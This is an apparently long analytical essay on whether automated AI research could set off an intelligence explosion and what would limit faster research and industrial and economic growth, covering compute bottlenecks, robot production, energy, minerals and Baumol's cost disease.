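### Computing power for experiments

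AI research needs computers for experiments as well as for running automated researchers. Whether a shortage of computers would stop an intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, which measures how easily one replaces the other. If it is above 1, a larger workforce can compensate for scarce computers, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the supply of computers caps research effort, however many automated researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of human researchers could cause one, which they consider fairly implausible.

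One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, or how easily one can replace the other. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, the two were probably good substitutes.

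Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of this analysis. When they counted the total computing power available for research, the elasticity was 2.58, well above 1. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model each company could run, it was −0.10. Their theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments. The answers differ because a unit of computing became cheaper while leading models grew so large that an experiment on that scale became more expensive.

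Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research computing for most of them, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of possible large experiments constant over time, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate relies on better data, but allowing for the size of leading models reversed its result, and this should have made no difference if the estimate described research correctly.

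The practical question is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do this. More efficient algorithms alone would not remove the limit, because they would improve experiments and leading models equally. An AI company could largely answer this question by checking how often ideas that work in small models also work in large ones.

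Training data could also be a limit. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. AI research is less exposed to this shortage than most fields because an AI agent can change a program, run it and learn from the result.

### More capable AI and cheaper AI

The calculations with *r* treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead divides research into tasks that depend on one another. AI can improve in *capability*, the share of these tasks it can do, or in *efficiency*, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on tasks it already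 does.

A software explosion requires AI both to need less computing power and to take on new tasks. The work left to people would limit progress if AI became more efficient but could not take on new tasks. If AI took on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the developer would have to spread the same computers over more work. Each kind of improvement has its own version of *r*, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates.

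Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured in logarithms, gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people, which gives a return of 3.45. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He does not treat this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations, which is a more robust result.

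That ranking may overstate the importance of capability. Tadepalli estimated the distribution of research work from 96 tasks in METR's test set, which consists mostly of software work. If real AI research contains more work that calls for judgment, AI with longer time horizons will automate less of it than he calculates. But human-level AI could, by definition, do nearly all AI research, so the main remaining limits would be efficiency and computing power.

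The efficiency estimate is very uncertain. Published estimates of annual improvement range from about 9% to more than threefold. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Cunningham and colleagues list efficiency growth inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns that company data could resolve. Tadepalli's model does not include computing power for experiments, so the limit Whitfill and Wu examined could prevent an explosion even if both of his conditions held.

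### The time each round takes

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling in speed took two years, the AI would then think twice as fast and complete the next doubling in one year. The one after that would take six months, and so on, with speed becoming infinite after four years.

The argument that growth could become infinite by a fixed date requires rounds of improvement to become arbitrarily short. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether this can happen. If rounds have a minimum length, only a limited number fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time. The usual equations leave out this limit because they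 treat improvement as continuous.

Some cycles of AI improving AI are much faster than others. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the program that manages its tools, but training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the fast cycles to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

Training runs can currently last three months or more. The tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate would require software to double in efficiency about every two weeks. If every round of improvement included a three-month training run, each round would have to make software about 100 times as efficient, which seems very hard to achieve. Developers might avoid the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, and greater efficiency would also shorten training. Nobody knows how much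 either could help.

Ord thinks an explosion might begin with growth speeding up as AI shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds could shrink no further, growth would settle at a high but constant rate, then slow as AI approached some ceiling. That ceiling could be well below the best possible intelligence, for instance because training data lacked information on many subjects. These limits would not make the process safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of AI progress every year.

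### Evidence from AI companies

AI already does a growing share of AI research. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but it published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check which kinds of work AI had taken over.

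Tadepalli's model helps to show why 26% might have only a modest effect. If AI can do a share *a* of research tasks, even unlimited computing power can multiply research capacity by no more than

(1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At his central value of 0.61, automating 26% of the work could raise capacity by a factor of at most 2.2. At 50% the maximum is about 6, and at 90% it is more than 350. Anthropic's categories may not correspond exactly to the tasks in the model. Still, the calculation suggests that a limited acceleration so far says little about what would happen near full automation.

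Other results are mixed. An automated system has generated research ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. AI has also found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did. But OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks that take people a few hours, and GPT-6 failed some debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

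Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the loop can sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without additional staff or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point compounds to about a 2.4-fold increase in research productivity, while the threshold requires a fourfold increase.

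On these figures the loop is too weak to sustain itself. But two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in their note for METR, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The gain per point has also been rising. Ord argues that the choice of scale can determine whether progress appears to accelerate. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

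AI progress can speed up before the loop reaches this threshold, because companies keep adding staff and computers. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, but the loop might still fade if the company stopped expanding. The faster progress would be evidence of an explosion only if the pace kept rising without that expansion.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not improve every ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow skills, such as making a training program score better on a test, from the broad skills that most valuable work requires. AI could improve very quickly at narrow skills, where a computer can check each attempt, and much more slowly at broad ones. Such an explosion would produce AI that is extraordinarily good at AI research, but people would still do much of the other work.

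## Faster research and faster industrial expansion

AI could speed up science and engineering even if it never set off an intelligence explosion. An AI that does a chemist's work adds to the supply of chemists, and its owner can add more by buying computers, even if the software doesn't improve. If the supply of researchers grew fast enough, it would cause a technology explosion, a large and sustained rise in the overall rate of technological progress. An industrial explosion is rapid physical growth in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that both would probably follow human-level AI unless people agreed to slow down.

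### Growth in research effort

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability becomes ten times cheaper each year and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. While AI does little research, its growth barely affects total research effort. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, its growth mostly determines how fast the total grows.

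For the decade after that point, they describe a conservative scenario with no software loop and no further growth in the computing power used for each training run. Software efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year and computing power for running AI doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year. The efficiency figure is less conservative than it looks, because much of the past gain seems to have depended on ever larger training runs. Without any efficiency gains, additional computers would still double research effort every year. Doubling computing power every year for a decade would increase it about a thousandfold. A dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing power in new chips each year, or 20 times as much after a decade, so the stock of chips would have to be worth about 50 times as much.

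### A century of progress in a decade

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics, the idea production function:

growth rate of *A* = α · *S*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, measured by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. *S* is research effort, measured by the number of researchers, and α is a constant. As in the software loop, λ reflects how much additional researchers speed up progress, and β reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. With λ at 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.68 times as fast. With β at 2.4, keeping the same pace after technology doubles takes about nine times as many researchers.

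Both values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They estimated that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. Their value for β depends on the value they assumed for λ, and is 3.1 if λ is 1.

When research effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. At this normal rate, technology improves about 3.5-fold in a century. The ratio λ/β, which corresponds to *r* in the software loop, is only about 0.3, so general technology does not accelerate by itself. A lasting speed-up requires research effort that keeps growing quickly.

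Suppose total effort doubles at the moment AI matches human researchers. Technology growth rises from 1.25% to about 2.1% a year, which few people would notice. What happens next depends on how fast effort grows. If it grows at a continuous rate *g*, and *A* starts at 1, the exact solution after *t* years is

*A*^β = 1 + 0.0125 · β · 2^λ · (e^(λ*gt*) − 1) / (λ*g*).

If effort doubles every year, *g* is ln 2, or 0.69. After ten years the right-hand side is about 18.5, so technology has grown 3.4-fold, which would normally take 97 years. If effort grows fivefold every year, *g* is 1.61 and the right-hand side after ten years is about 7,300, so technology has grown 41-fold, which would normally take 297 years.

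MacAskill and Moorhouse solved the fivefold case numerically and report a rise of "around 50x", which would take more than 300 years at the normal rate. Their figure is somewhat too high, but correcting it to 41-fold removes only 16 of those years, so their conclusion still holds.

Most of the progress would come late. With yearly doubling, the first year brings about two years' worth of normal progress, the first five years bring 26, and the tenth year alone brings 16. Governments would see a modest acceleration for some time before a dramatic one.

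Uncertainty about β does not affect the number of years, because a higher β slows the ordinary century in the same proportion. The value of λ matters more. With yearly doubling, a λ of 0.5 gives 63 years of progress and a λ of 1 gives 120. There is some reason to expect a high λ for AI, because copies of an AI would not become less able as their numbers grew. According to research that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers comes from a fall in average ability as the profession expands.

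The paper also tests a harsher assumption, which it credits to Phil Trammell. AI researchers might first take on the work that many of them can do at once, leaving steps that have to wait for one another. Growth would then rise with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort would add the same amount to the growth rate. Multiplying effort by ten million would raise growth about 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. The paper concedes that "the case no longer seems clear", especially since this version leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

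The case is weaker than claimed, because growth reaches 13 times its starting rate only at the end of the decade. It climbs steadily from a much lower level and averages about seven and a half times the starting rate, which yields some 76 years of progress. If effort only doubled each year, the same assumption would yield 41 years.

### Experiments, trials and equipment

Much of science consists of building apparatus and waiting for results, which the basic equation leaves out. A drug that is supposed to protect patients for five years takes at least five years to test fully, however many AI systems study the data. Better drug candidates would reduce the number of failed trials but would not shorten the successful ones.

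MacAskill and Moorhouse test the effect of scarce equipment by splitting research effort into thinking (weight 0.7) and physical labour and capital (weight 0.3). The weights come from the share of US research spending that goes to labour. The table adds a case in which the physical part does not grow. Each figure in the table is the number of years of normal progress that fit into one decade.

| Version of the model | Effort doubles yearly | Effort grows fivefold yearly |
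|---|---|---|
| Basic equation | 97 | 297 |
| Physical labour and equipment stay fixed | 56 | 183 |
| Logarithmic returns, with ideas no harder to find | 41 | 76 |

Progress is at least four times the normal rate in every version, but achieving a century of progress in a decade depends on fairly favourable assumptions. The second row may still be too optimistic, because its formula assumes that more thinking can always partly make up for missing equipment. If some experiments had no substitute, progress in the fields that need them could stall.

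One reply is that overall progress is an average across fields, so it could amount to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. The arithmetic is correct, although a field's share of the economy can shrink when its products become cheap. But "a century in a decade" would then mean something different from a repeat of the century after 1925, which brought antibiotics, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons as well as theorems. A decade of extraordinary progress in software and ordinary progress in medicine would raise different problems, and probably fewer military ones.

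The better reply is that researchers could learn more from each experiment. With abundant AI labour, a laboratory could spend the equivalent of thousands of years of thought on choosing one experiment and analysing its results. It could also search old data for answers that nobody had looked for, and replace some physical tests with simulations. High returns would attract investment in new laboratories, where people directed by AI could run more experiments in parallel until robots took over.

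AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much AI can speed up a single step of research. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. But AlphaFold mainly predicts final shapes, and later steps still depend on laboratory work, which reveals other properties that matter for drugs.

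The authors allow for such obstacles by assuming that a century of progress in a decade would take a 10,000-fold increase in research effort, rather than the 1,000-fold increase the basic equation implies. Their conservative scenario provides a ten-million-fold increase, 1,000 times what they assume is needed. But this margin helps only if more thinking continues to produce useful results, and under the logarithmic version it does not. They also accept that a fixed lag of a few years might delay the acceleration.

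### From directed workers to self-building factories

Industrial expansion could begin before there were many capable robots. AI systems could design machines, plan factories and guide human workers through building them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to pick up gradually in this phase, since the number of workers still limits it. In the next phase, robots take over the manual work, including mining, construction and the assembly of more robots.

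In the second phase, a shortage of workers would no longer limit investment, as Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Modern economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be free to staff them. If factories could produce their own workers, far more output could go into expansion.

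A constant doubling time soon leads to very large numbers. One million robots that doubled every year would become just over a billion after ten years. If they doubled every two years, there would be only 32 million by then. If they doubled every six months, there would be about a trillion, and at roughly one kilowatt each they would use some fifty times as much power as humanity does today. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on the doubling time and on the point at which doubling has to stop.

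### Estimates of the doubling time

A robot could pay for itself within months. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would earn back its price in about six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a $100,000 robot and get a payback time of under six months. These payback times are not doubling times for industry, because they rely on today's wages, which competition from robots would push down, and because a company that wants a second robot also needs steel, electricity and a place to build it.

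Binder therefore works from US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* he replaces human labour with robots and computers across 398 industries, keeps all other production methods as they were in 2017, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. After allowing for costlier mining, a switch from fossil fuels and construction delays, he finds that output would double every 9 to 14 months. The 9-month figure requires factories to run every hour of the week. Making robots and computers ten times as expensive slows growth surprisingly little, because they are a small part of what an industrial economy has to build.

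Some output would go to consumption, however. Under standard assumptions about how much people save, Binder's doubling time lengthens to between 1.2 and 2.2 years. He thinks countries and companies would reinvest heavily to keep up with one another. He may be right, but the forecast then depends partly on how strongly they compete. He estimates that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth takes a little over three doublings, so later doublings would need another source of demand, such as an arms race or large projects in space.

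Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) also assumes full automation, and Binder says its estimate is in line with his own, about a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* relaxes his assumption that production methods stay fixed. Builders could, for example, make cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, or choose methods that use more labour, since labour would be cheap. This lowers his central estimate to between four and eight months.

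Shulman goes further and, according to 80,000 Hours, thinks the machine economy might copy all its components every few months, which he regards as possibly conservative. He assumes that robots and computers eventually become at least as good as living things, some of which reproduce in days. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar comparison with fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs and can double their total mass in less than a week.

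The comparison with living things is good evidence that no law of nature prevents complicated machines from copying themselves quickly. It is weak evidence about how fast industry would grow in the first decades after human-level AI, because fruit flies feed on ready-made organic matter, while a factory depends on mines, smelters and power stations.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
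|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, worked example | About 2.5 years | A factory can copy itself in two years; three-quarters of factories do so |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, with consumption | 1.2–2.2 years | Full automation; 2017 production methods |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, without consumption growth | 9–14 months | The same, with all output reinvested |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* | 4–8 months | Improved methods; all output reinvested |
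| Shulman, in the 80,000 Hours interview | Every few months | Machines at least as good as biology |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, peak rate | Possibly days or weeks | Very advanced technology |

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different technology. The figures of a year or two require no inventions beyond those that automate labour, so they are the most useful for the early part of the period. They are also upper limits on speed, since they describe an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, judged that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, because Binder shows what follows from full automation but leaves open whether it will happen.

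### The first doubling

Today's economy is a poor starting point for such growth because it produces too many consumer goods and services and too few machines and metals. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models how the United States could shift its production, holding consumption steady at first. Machinery and metals output could double within months. Energy takes longest because it is already a large sector and each new power station needs a lot of equipment. Under the most plausible assumptions about saving and construction times, the energy sector doubles after four to five years. The second doubling is much faster. If the economy invests half its output, for example, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

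In the model, a planner chooses the best investments from the first day of full automation. Real investors would make mistakes, wait for proof that the technology worked and compete for the same electrical transformers. But the starting economy would probably be different too, because companies would have begun building for AI before full automation arrived. In a simpler version of the model, investing even 0.1% of national income in the automated sector doubles total output in about twelve years, so the long-run result does not depend on an immediate national effort.

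### Robot production in 2026

Robot makers would have to expand from a small base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from Epoch AI, estimated output in 2025 and its recent growth:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
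| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

The rapid doubling of humanoid robot output is weak evidence that an industrial explosion has begun, because doubling is easy when output is tiny. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since few of the robots can do useful work. Output of robotic arms, which have long been useful in factories, takes eight years to double.

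A sudden improvement in robots' abilities would change demand for them. Denain and Rivière studied how manufacturers responded to earlier shocks. In the Second World War, yearly growth in US fighter aircraft production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. The United States took four years to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing, despite wartime urgency and vast public funding. If a similar shock reached robotics at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think output could exceed 15 million only if things went unusually well.

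If each humanoid did the work of four people by running day and night, a year's output of 10 million would replace about 40 million workers, only about 1% of the global workforce. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and leave out robots that help build robots, so their forecast covers the slow beginning of an industrial explosion. In the model from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, more than 20 million robots are in use about four years after full automation, and hundreds of millions after eight.

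A shortage of parts could delay this expansion more than the construction of factories. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car factory can take less than a year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gear mechanisms that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's entire output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly thirty times the number made in 2025. Reducers do not need the extreme precision of computer chips, and Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase in output plausible if demand surged. The shortage would probably delay the expansion by only a few years.

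Computer chips are a harder case. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued that advanced chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling every year. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to overbuild. But an item's share of costs does not show how hard it is to replace. Input-output tables record dollar values averaged over whole sectors, so a machine that only one company can make would barely show up in them. Binder accepts that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck.

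### Energy, minerals and land

Energy is the most serious physical limit in the first decade. Doubling the energy supply in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, but US electricity generation barely grew between the late 2000s and the early 2020s. Binder estimates that an economy that had grown severalfold would have used up the cheap oil reserves, so new power plants would eventually have to be built without cheap oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

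Reliance on solar power could also limit economic growth. A contributor to the online discussion *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* notes that solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. An economy that relied entirely on solar power, and used as much electricity per unit of output as before, could not grow by more than 100% a year. With present panels, this would rule out doubling every few months, but not every year or two.

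Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would slow growth only slightly. Copper poses the most difficulty among the common metals. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that an economy ten times larger would have to mine ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% today, using more than three times as much equipment per tonne of copper.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that enough solar power for a hundredfold increase in energy use would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times all known and estimated resources. They suggest that better technology could extract the rest from ordinary rock, which is about 0.006% copper. This is doubtful, because below about 0.1% the copper atoms are usually locked inside other minerals, and Binder reports estimates that freeing them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Substituting aluminium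 is a better solution, since it is abundant and already carries the current in most overhead power lines.

Land would not limit growth early either. The same hundredfold increase would take all the sunlight that falls on just under 2% of the oceans, or on a similar area of desert. Ordinary solar panels convert only about a fifth of the light they receive, so they would have to cover an area close to a tenth of the oceans, or about a quarter of the world's land. That would be an enormous project, but an economy would need it only after doubling six or seven times. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman expects the final limit on Earth to be waste heat, which would warm the planet if machines released it faster than it could escape into space. He estimates that using 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would still provide about a million watts per person, enough for 10,000 robots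 that each used as much power as a human body.

### Dexterity and permits

The doubling times all assume robots that can do nearly any manual job. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare today's robots' general dexterity to that of "an extremely drunk person". Binder thinks the missing part is control. Surgeons already operate through robotic arms, and technicians have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so the hardware can do skilled work when someone competent controls it. People with simple hook prostheses also farm and weld. His examples are persuasive for factories, where engineers can redesign the job to suit the machine, but less so for repairs in old buildings. An industrial explosion could mostly do without such repairs.

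AI's ability to control robots might lag well behind its other abilities. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) builds on the old observation that computers find seeing and moving harder than logic. In a numerical example, Bara assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work. AI then takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years.

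Those dates depend on computing power growing by 22% a year. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, the gap between the two dates would shrink from about 80 years to 18. Bara also chose a very wide difference in difficulty. His figures for current systems are consistent with a ratio as low as 100, which would make the gap five years at the faster growth rate. Better software would shorten it further. An industrial explosion could therefore begin anywhere from a few years to a few decades after human-level AI, and this delay is one of the least certain quantities in the argument.

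A few tasks that resist automation would not stop growth immediately. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could rise 20-fold before labour ran short again. This assumes that they could learn the remaining work, which might take years of practice.

Permits may be the most underrated obstacle, since many rich countries take years to approve a power line or a mine. Shulman responds that some places would allow rapid building and become enormously rich. He says the United Arab Emirates could do this, and expects stricter countries to relax their rules once they saw the results. The incentive would be strong, but the calculation of yearly doubling is for an economy with the full range of US industries. A small, permissive state would have to import chips, machine tools and metals until it could make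 them itself, and the supplying countries could refuse to sell.

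## Explosive economic growth: the theory and its bottlenecks

Forecasts of an industrial explosion measure physical things such as robots, steel and electricity. Economic growth also includes services such as haircuts, court cases and nursing care, so it could stay modest while factories multiplied. Researchers usually call growth explosive when it is about ten times as fast as today's. Tom Davidson's 2021 report used a threshold of more than 30% annual growth in world output. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adopts this threshold and also requires output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recovery from a disaster. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, provided that developers build sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive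 growth at about even, and warn against high confidence.

A one-time jump in output can look like explosive growth while it lasts. Suppose AI doubles what the economy produces and then improves no further. Over 20 years, this adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. If the doubling takes two years, output grows by more than 40% a year, which meets the definition of explosive growth. In both cases growth then returns to its old rate. Erdil and Besiroglu count such a surge as one of three routes to explosive growth and accept that it might be temporary. The other two, a rapidly expanding workforce of AI systems and technology that improves faster as the economy grows, could keep growth high for much longer.

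### Why growth is steady today

US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2026, *AI and Our Economic Future*). The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023; revised journal version 2026) argues that growth has been this steady because an economy that produces more can build more capital, such as machines, but can't build more workers.

How much this difference restrains growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Trammell and Korinek conclude that the elasticity between capital and labour is at most 1 today. Each additional machine then adds less output than the one before, because there are too few people to work with the machines. Lasting growth has to come from technology that makes workers more productive, and this technology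 has improved by about 2% a year in rich countries. The stock of machines grows in step with output, and workers keep a roughly constant share of income.

### When machines do all the work

If machines could do every job, including building more machines, output would be proportional to capital. Let *A* be the output that one unit of capital produces in a year, *s* the share of output that people save and invest, and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year. Capital and output then both grow at the rate

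*g* = *s* · *A* − *d*.

With saving at 30% and depreciation at 5%, growth is 5% a year if *A* is one third, and 31% if *A* is 1.2. Full automation removes the limit that a fixed workforce imposes, but explosive growth at this saving rate also requires machines to produce more than their own value in a year. If people saved half their income, an *A* of 0.7 would be enough.

Cheap AI workers could raise *A* that far. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which workers, human or digital, have a weight of 0.7 in production and ordinary capital has a weight of 0.3. They find that growth exceeds 30% a year if the equipment for one AI worker costs no more than $150,000 · *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output saved. They estimate that computing power equal to a human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, saving 20% of output would be enough.

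This result requires AI software as efficient as the brain, but no further technological progress. It also assumes negligible wear, which is optimistic for computer chips. If machines lost a fifth of their value each year, the economy would have to save about a third of its output instead. The $15,000 covers only the equivalent of a brain, not a body, so fully replacing a builder or a nurse would cost more.

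Better technology would raise *A* over time, and the growth rate would rise with it. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double in number in one year and triple in the next. Under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough as people grow richer to prevent this acceleration. It could if their willingness to postpone consumption fell quickly enough as their wealth rose.

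Natural resources would slow this growth without necessarily stopping it. In one version of the model, land and other resources earn 5% of income and growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital earns a third of income, roughly as it does today. Technological progress of 1% a year would therefore produce growth of 20% instead of 1.5%, still below the threshold for explosive growth. This version assumes that machines can partly replace scarce resources. If they could not, resources would take a rising share of income and eventually limit growth.

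Trammell and Korinek add that full automation does not require a sudden leap in technology. Wages rise as an economy grows, so a machine that can do all human work will eventually become worth buying, even if it is far too expensive at first. But a machine that cost a thousand times too much today would need about 350 years of 2% wage growth to become competitive. This argument implies that rapid growth is likely at some point, but the case for expecting it in the years after human-level AI depends on machines becoming much cheaper.

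### Bottlenecks and Baumol's cost disease

Until machines can do everything, the remaining human work may hold the economy back. Suppose production needs two equally important inputs, machine work *M* and human work *H*, both set to 1 today. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, output is

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*M* + 0.5/*H*).

If machine and human work have equal weight in production and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, ten times as much machine work raises output by only 82% when human work stays fixed. Even unlimited machine work cannot more than double output, because production still requires human work. If machines take over work with 90% of the weight, output can rise at most tenfold.

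In general, if people still do work with weight *w* and the elasticity is σ, the maximum is *w*^(−σ/(1 − σ)) times today's output. Small differences in elasticity have enormous effects:

| Weight of the work people still do | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 1% | 3.2 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

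At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no limit. The limits at lower elasticities also assume that nobody changes jobs. If all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tenth of the work, it would have ten times as much human labour, and the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold.

A ceiling on output also doesn't rule out a period of explosive growth. At 30% a year, output takes almost nine years to rise tenfold, so an economy with room to grow tenfold might grow explosively for several years before it slowed. That would depend on how quickly machines took over the rest of the work.

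As machine work becomes abundant, its price falls and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. In the two-input example, its share of spending falls from half to 9% when it grows tenfold. Most spending then goes to human work, so more machine work adds little to total output. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who studied services such as live music. Musicians perform a quartet no faster than two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become relatively expensive. Computing shows the same pattern. Jones points out that someone with a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive.

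In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this mechanism to explain why two centuries of automation have not accelerated growth. In their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remainder each year produces growth of about 2%, if investment in machines keeps up. Growth of 30% would require automating about 12% of the remainder each year. An economy can therefore automate most of its work and still grow slowly. If machines take over everything, including research, this limit disappears and growth can become explosive.

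Nobody knows the right elasticity for AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. All these values describe an economy in which people can do things that machines cannot. If AI could do a task as well as a person, machines and people would be perfect substitutes in that task, whatever the elasticity between tasks. Past elasticities can help show how much the remaining human work would hold back growth, but they give no reason to expect any particular work to remain human.

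### Automating research

Automating research could speed up growth even if people were still needed in factories and hospitals. Trammell and Korinek find that the effect is uncertain if AI automates only research. For technology in general, the returns to research effort, *r*, are only about a third, too low for automated research alone to keep growth accelerating. Growth would rise for a time, then fall back to a rate that still depended on population growth.

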